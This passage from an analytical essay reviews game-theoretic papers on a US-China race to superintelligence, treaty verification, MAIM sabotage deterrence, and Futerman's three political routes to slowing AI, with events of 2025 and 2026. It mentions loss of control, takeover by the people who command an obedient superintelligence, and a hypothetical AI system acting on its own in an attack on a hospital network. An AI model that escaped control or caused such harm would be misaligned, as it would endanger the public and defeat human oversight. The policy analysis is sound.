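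Katzke and Futerman also claim that verification "could be far from perfect", because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. Their payoffs, with two transposed table entries corrected, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. On those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build it, with equally bad results, if the United States doesn't. In that case, the United States should race unless it is more than 90% confident that China will hold back. The example leaves out war and coups, which would lower the 90% threshold. The two thresholds would require very different inspection regimes, and Katzke and Futerman don't establish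 which is closer to the truth.

### Checking on a rival

Katzke and Futerman draw on political scientists who study inspections in explaining why arms control is rare even though arms races are expensive. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a state is complying, but what they see may also help its enemies. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, and when the technology is used throughout the economy and army. AI in general has both features, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty covering all of it to work.

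They think superintelligence is different because no economy can depend on it before it is built, and the huge data centres needed to develop it would stand out from ordinary ones. Counting buildings that satellites can already see would reveal no new secrets. States could keep the computers that run military AI at other sites, where inspectors would have no reason to go. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could catch some of what satellites miss.

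The weak point is distinguishing a superintelligence project from a commercial one. Companies train their most capable general models in the largest data centres and sell them to customers, and each model may be a step towards superintelligence. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power supply and still not know which model went too far. A treaty could instead cap the size of all training runs, but that would restrict civilian AI, which Katzke and Futerman hope to leave mostly alone. They also concede that control would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

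*The Manhattan Trap* treats enforcement as a smaller problem than Futerman did in August. It argues that once leaders understand how dangerous a race is, a treaty is unlikely to need enforcing, and that fear of war may be enough to deter cheating. But the treaty is supposed to prevent that same war. Even if two rational governments would keep the bargain, the moratorium described in August also has to restrain private groups, future governments and countries that never signed. The paper therefore makes a better case for a limited agreement between the United States and China than for a permanent ban.

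### What later papers made of the argument

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the American institute RAND work out when each game applies. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, the added risk harms both. For example, if AGI is worth 100 to the first country and 20 to the second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, that country gains a quarter of the difference of 80, which is 20. If the harm to each country is below 20, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 20, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

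This model is more neutral than Futerman's because it doesn't assume which side of the line the world is on. It is also less informative about a moratorium than it may appear, because it assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so "restraint" means only going at the normal pace. In a version with many rounds, restraint becomes easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

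In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning the race would let a state dominate its rivals, which Katzke and Futerman had granted. The state may need a very long lead, and theft or sabotage could prevent it from getting one. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoff is 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. Lowering the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 does not remove the dilemma. They remove it by lowering the payoff for racing alone to 3, because dominance is doubtful, and raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation also reduces other risks. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side reciprocates is above one in three. They care more about the order of the payoffs than their size, but the order depends on how much cooperation would achieve, which is much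 of what sceptics dispute. They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to, and argue that no rival is certain to.

They also add to the argument about loss of control. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value, because a developer that can't risk stopping has little use for a warning. Both points hold even if superintelligence gives nobody a decisive advantage, so they don't depend on the assumptions of *The Manhattan Trap*.

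*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, treats the trust dilemma as one of four possible situations. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and measures the harm from losing control on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. By the paper's formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest that depends heavily on speed will both race if that harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Futerman's trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each does best to hold back whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8.

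The outcome can change when the race is unequal. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both sides follow the same policy, then at costs between roughly 1 and 3.7 the leader holds back and the other side races to overtake it. This complicates Futerman's argument, because his model treats the two sides as equals. If the United States had a comfortable lead, it could prefer to hold back while China gambled on racing.

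Extinction would presumably harm a state far more than 1.6 times as much as victory would benefit it, so on these numbers a government that believed in the 15% risk should want a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues still judge that the room for one "currently appears limited", because it depends on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. They argue that concern is growing, and cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. That is evidence of concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still refuse to fall behind, and America's 2025 AI action plan had "Winning the Race" in its title.

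Doubt about superintelligence also weakens the argument about war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They don't rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and because an attack would become more likely if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

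Katzke and Futerman would answer that a rival that doesn't believe in superintelligence isn't racing, so there is no reason to race against it. But beliefs can differ between countries and change quickly. A government that believes in the advantage, and thinks its rival doesn't yet, can race with little fear of attack and has a motive to finish before the rival comes to believe in it too. It may then gain more from racing alone than from an agreement that the rival sees no need to sign. This is probably the most serious objection to *The Manhattan Trap*, whose conclusion depends on both governments being worried at the same time.

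Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would defeat a ban enforced through data centres. They put more hope in joint safety research and in sharing the results freely. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other's bombs to go off by accident. Likewise, no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing safety research requires much less of governments than a moratorium does, and it would make whichever country built superintelligence first less likely to cause a disaster. But a country that felt safer might also build faster, and alignment research would not stop the people in charge of an obedient superintelligence from using it to seize power.

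## 2025 and 2026: three political routes to slowing, and what events show

*The Manhattan Trap* argued that two worried governments should both hold back, but said little about how a government would come to worry. Futerman addressed this on the EA Forum in 2025, after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July. He described three routes by which politics could slow AI, driven by everyday worries, fear of extinction, and national security. He also warned that the routes interfere with each other, because a government that starts to understand what AGI could do may decide to race.

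### Everyday worries

The first route doesn't depend on anyone believing in superintelligence. People lose their jobs to AI, or fear they will, and press politicians to rein in the companies. Worries about children's safety, deepfakes, privacy and fraud add to the distrust. Politicians then stop helping the companies or pass rules that slow them down. Even a rule with a different purpose might slow them down. Futerman thought that perhaps no existing model was politically neutral enough to satisfy an honest reading of Trump's order against "woke AI", and that companies would have to work out how to make one that was. He considered that reading very unlikely to prevail.

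This route can work only if AI spreads through the economy before superintelligence arrives, so that enough people feel the effects to become a political force. If companies automate their own research first, they might build superintelligence while most voters still have their jobs.

It also depends on the race with China remaining a secondary concern, since governments often override domestic objections in the name of national survival. Futerman thought this was still possible in 2025. Officials in Washington talked constantly about a race, but they mostly meant general technological competition and disagreed about how much economic dominance mattered. He had sounded more alarmed in 2024, when he wrote that people connected to US politics were telling him Aschenbrenner's essay might be doing more damage than he had feared.

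He also worried that the coalition might win the wrong restrictions. A labour movement could limit how employers use AI but leave research alone, so that companies kept far more capable systems in-house than they released. He had made a similar objection to deployment rules in 2023. The problem may be worse than he suggests, because limits on deployment would also reduce the job losses that hold the coalition together. But sales help pay for research, so a company that can't sell its models may have less to spend on the next one.

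### Fear of extinction

In the second route, the one AI safety researchers usually have in mind, the danger becomes obvious, the US government takes it seriously, and a treaty with China or a domestic crackdown on superintelligence projects becomes politically possible. Futerman saw a weak version of this in Britain, where concern about existential risk led the government to create the AI Security Institute, which studies and tests advanced models. A stronger version might still produce muddled policy, with safety advocates winning some decisions while security hawks and supporters of faster development won others.

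A slowdown could start with a frightened president. In Futerman's reading of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the danger alarms the president. Futerman thought Trump might push through a slowdown against Washington's wishes, as he had with tariffs. That would be harder if Washington had already united behind a race, or if AI companies had gained more lobbying power.

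More often, people hope for a warning shot, a visible AI accident or misuse that falls short of catastrophe but changes public opinion. Futerman agreed that one could help a great deal, but only if people blamed AI itself. Suppose criminals use an AI system to shut down a hospital network. If the public blames the criminals, the natural response is to give the defenders better AI, and development speeds up. Even if the system acted on its own, its maker could blame a faulty setup and promise to fix it. Futerman expected the fight over what such an event meant to last days or weeks, and thought the side whose story people already knew would have the advantage.

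He added that a warning shot doesn't have to be good evidence of existential risk. He thinks public reactions to nuclear accidents have often been wildly out of proportion to the danger, and that the same could happen with AI. This is plausible, but relying on it would be an uncomfortable strategy, because his 2023 case rested on the public's right to decide which risks to accept, and people who misread an accident are not really making that decision. Their support could also disappear once experts explained what had happened.

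### National security as a reason to stop

On the third route, officials accept that superintelligence could bring military dominance but conclude that nobody, including their own country, can safely build it. *The Manhattan Trap* made one such argument. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made another in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each power watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to sabotage any that looks like a bid for dominance. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman had described such attacks as a danger of racing, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of them to deter states from seeking dominance.

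The threat works only if a rival notices the project, is willing to risk war over it, and can damage it. If each condition is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of stopping the project is about 51%. Futerman listed ways each could fail. Spies might miss the project. China might understand superintelligence less well than the United States does and see no reason to fight over it. The United States might put its data centres under water or inside a mountain, or suspect that China had done so. Any of these could persuade officials that racing was safer.

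The route also assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, which many people in AI safety doubt. Without that assumption, officials who want to beat China have much less reason to stop. They might instead fear that terrorists will get advanced models, but Futerman expected them to respond to that threat, too, by building better AI for defenders.

His historical example was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. It shows that rivals can give up a useful technology for security reasons. But the case for limits had to be made again in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan proposed the missile shield known as "Star Wars", and Futerman thinks the shield's supporters mostly won that argument. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

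Futerman also feared that security officials committed to beating China might come to play down warnings of extinction from AI, though they had so far been receptive. He said the American security establishment had consistently played down nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and ruin harvests.

### Why a half-awake government may be the most dangerous

Futerman combined the routes into a curve plotting the world's safety as the US government becomes more "awake" to AGI. At the low end, officials barely think about superintelligence, so job losses or a modest concern about extinction can still slow AI, though perhaps not enough. In the middle, which he called the "valley of doom", they understand that AGI could bring enormous power, so they race to get it before China. Only the national security route remains open there, and it is fragile. At the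 high end, they also understand the danger and take the strongest measures to prevent a catastrophe.

Whether to alert a government therefore depends on how likely it is to get through the valley to full awareness, and on how safe the world would be if nobody alerted it. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 60% with an unaware government, 30% with a half-aware one and 90% with a fully aware one. Alerting the government is then worthwhile only if it has a better than even chance of becoming fully aware. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe with an unaware government is instead 40%, the government needs only about a 17% chance of becoming fully aware. These numbers are invented, as Futerman gives none, and his curve is a conjecture drawn without data.

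Futerman admits that "awake" is a confused concept. It combines knowing that superintelligence is possible, making it a priority, believing that it would bring a decisive advantage, and seeing it as a threat to survival. It also leaves open whether the government sees China or AI as the threat, which probably matters most. A government that went from ignorance to fearing AI without ever wanting to race would have no valley to cross. A government could also understand every danger and still race. The Baruch Plan failed even though American officials in 1946 knew what an atomic bomb could do.

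The vagueness also makes the curve hard to test. If a government learns about AGI and races, it is in the valley, and if it slows down, it has either crossed the valley or never entered it, so either result fits the curve. A test would have to measure what officials believed before seeing what they did. The warning still gives campaigners a reason to care about what they tell officials as well as how many they reach.

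### Five recommendations

Futerman first advised AI safety advocates to distinguish the race to superintelligence from the general technology race with China. An official could then support American chips, robots and commercial AI while opposing superintelligence. He thought neither the extinction route nor the security route was likely to work without this distinction. But officials would find the two races as hard to tell apart as the inspectors in *The Manhattan Trap* did.

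His second recommendation was to prepare for warning shots by spreading the right ideas and training people to explain them on television. He complained that AI safety researchers gave public communication low status and often did it amateurishly or in too much detail. None of them seemed ready for the days after a major accident, although Kokotajlo came closest. He also thought it unwise to rely on PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global pause, as the only attempt at a mass movement, but he didn't say that the group should stop. PauseAI's supporters remained confident. Maxime Fournes claimed in the title of an essay, listed on the forum's *AI moratorium* page in June 2026, that AI safety needed an effective social movement and that PauseAI was building it.

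Third, he wanted advocates to keep building the broad coalition, especially with labour. He thought they should support workers' concerns and expect something in return, such as support for limits on AI development. He cited the fight over a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected in July 2025, as an example of such a coalition. The 2023 plan had sought allies among AI ethics critics, but workers could bring many more votes.

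The fourth recommendation was to make the security case watertight before relying on it. Advocates of MAIM would have to explain in detail how a state would find and disable a hidden project. Futerman thinks they would also have to campaign, because good arguments alone don't change military doctrine. He noted that neoconservatives helped bring about the Iraq war over the objections of foreign policy realists.

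Finally, he called verification an absolute priority, because it would reduce the downsides of slowing and reassure hawks who expect China to cheat. This is the safest of the five, because better ways of checking on rivals would help on the second and third routes and, unlike a publicity campaign, are unlikely to push a government into the valley.

### The routes in 2026

Futerman wrote the post before the events of 2026, so matching them to his routes requires interpretation. The clearest case of the extinction route came in July, when the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Lawfare introduced the plan, *AI 2040*, as a "policy roadmap". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the six authors want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Several companies in several countries would then develop AI slowly and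 in the open, sharing everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The plan blurs the line Futerman drew in 2024. It aims only for delay, which he called slowing, but calls for the great-power agreement and verification that he associated with a moratorium. It also gives reasons from more than one route, including job loss, the concentration of power and loss of control. The plan provides little evidence about whether his scheme is correct, because no government had adopted it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

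Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's suggestion that companies might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. This would directly address the worry about development. A company that now uses 60% for research would have to cut its research computing to a third of today's level. Its research computing would return to today's level once its total computing power tripled, so regulators would have to keep tightening the limit. The rule could also strain an alliance with labour, because it pushes companies to put more AI into workplaces.

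In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, according to the forum's *AI moratorium* page. The bill restricts development, which Futerman feared a broad coalition would neglect. It is unclear which route the bill belongs to. A ban on superintelligence suggests fear of extinction, but Sanders has spent his career campaigning for workers and against corporate power, and had proposed the data-centre moratorium that March. The bill fits an ordinary populist revolt against large companies just as well, and that explanation doesn't depend on how awake the government is to AI.

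In July, Fortune (2026) reported on London politicians who treat AI as a security threat. Berger, whom it quoted, warned that leading AI companies were "racing towards superintelligence" while acknowledging that it could threaten humanity. This is the kind of security language Futerman hoped for, since it blames the companies' race rather than a foreign enemy. But the two main rivals are the United States and China, so British politicians give up less by talking this way than American or Chinese leaders would.

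The American government's position is harder to place on the curve. In July, Axios described the Trump administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety, amid continuing tension with China. If growing awareness mainly produced racing, the administration should have become less interested in safety as it learned more. Its change of mind is mild evidence against the simplest version of the valley. But an administration can take up safety and still want to win the race, and Futerman could reply that the administration had begun to see AI itself as the threat.

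Voluntary restraint by companies fits Futerman's three routes least well, because all three depend on government, even though his definition of slowing includes companies' safety policies. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If companies slowed down voluntarily, AI might arrive later without any of the political changes Futerman described. Companies would also still be deciding for everyone else, which was his main complaint in 2023.

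Futerman seems to have moved to a related subject. According to his forum profile, under the name Deogin, he is working on gradual disempowerment at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control of their economies and governments little by little as AI takes over their roles. That danger doesn't require a decisive military advantage, so it is closer to the worries about jobs and power on his first route than to *The Manhattan Trap*.

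The new topic doesn't imply a change of mind about slowing. In an undated comment on the same profile, Deogin called a pause in the very near future "very very unlikely" unless AI became a much bigger political issue. He suggested that campaigning before then mainly prepares a movement for that moment. The 2025 post treats warning shots the same way, as moments for a movement to prepare for. He added that this approach carries real risks, but did not say what they were.
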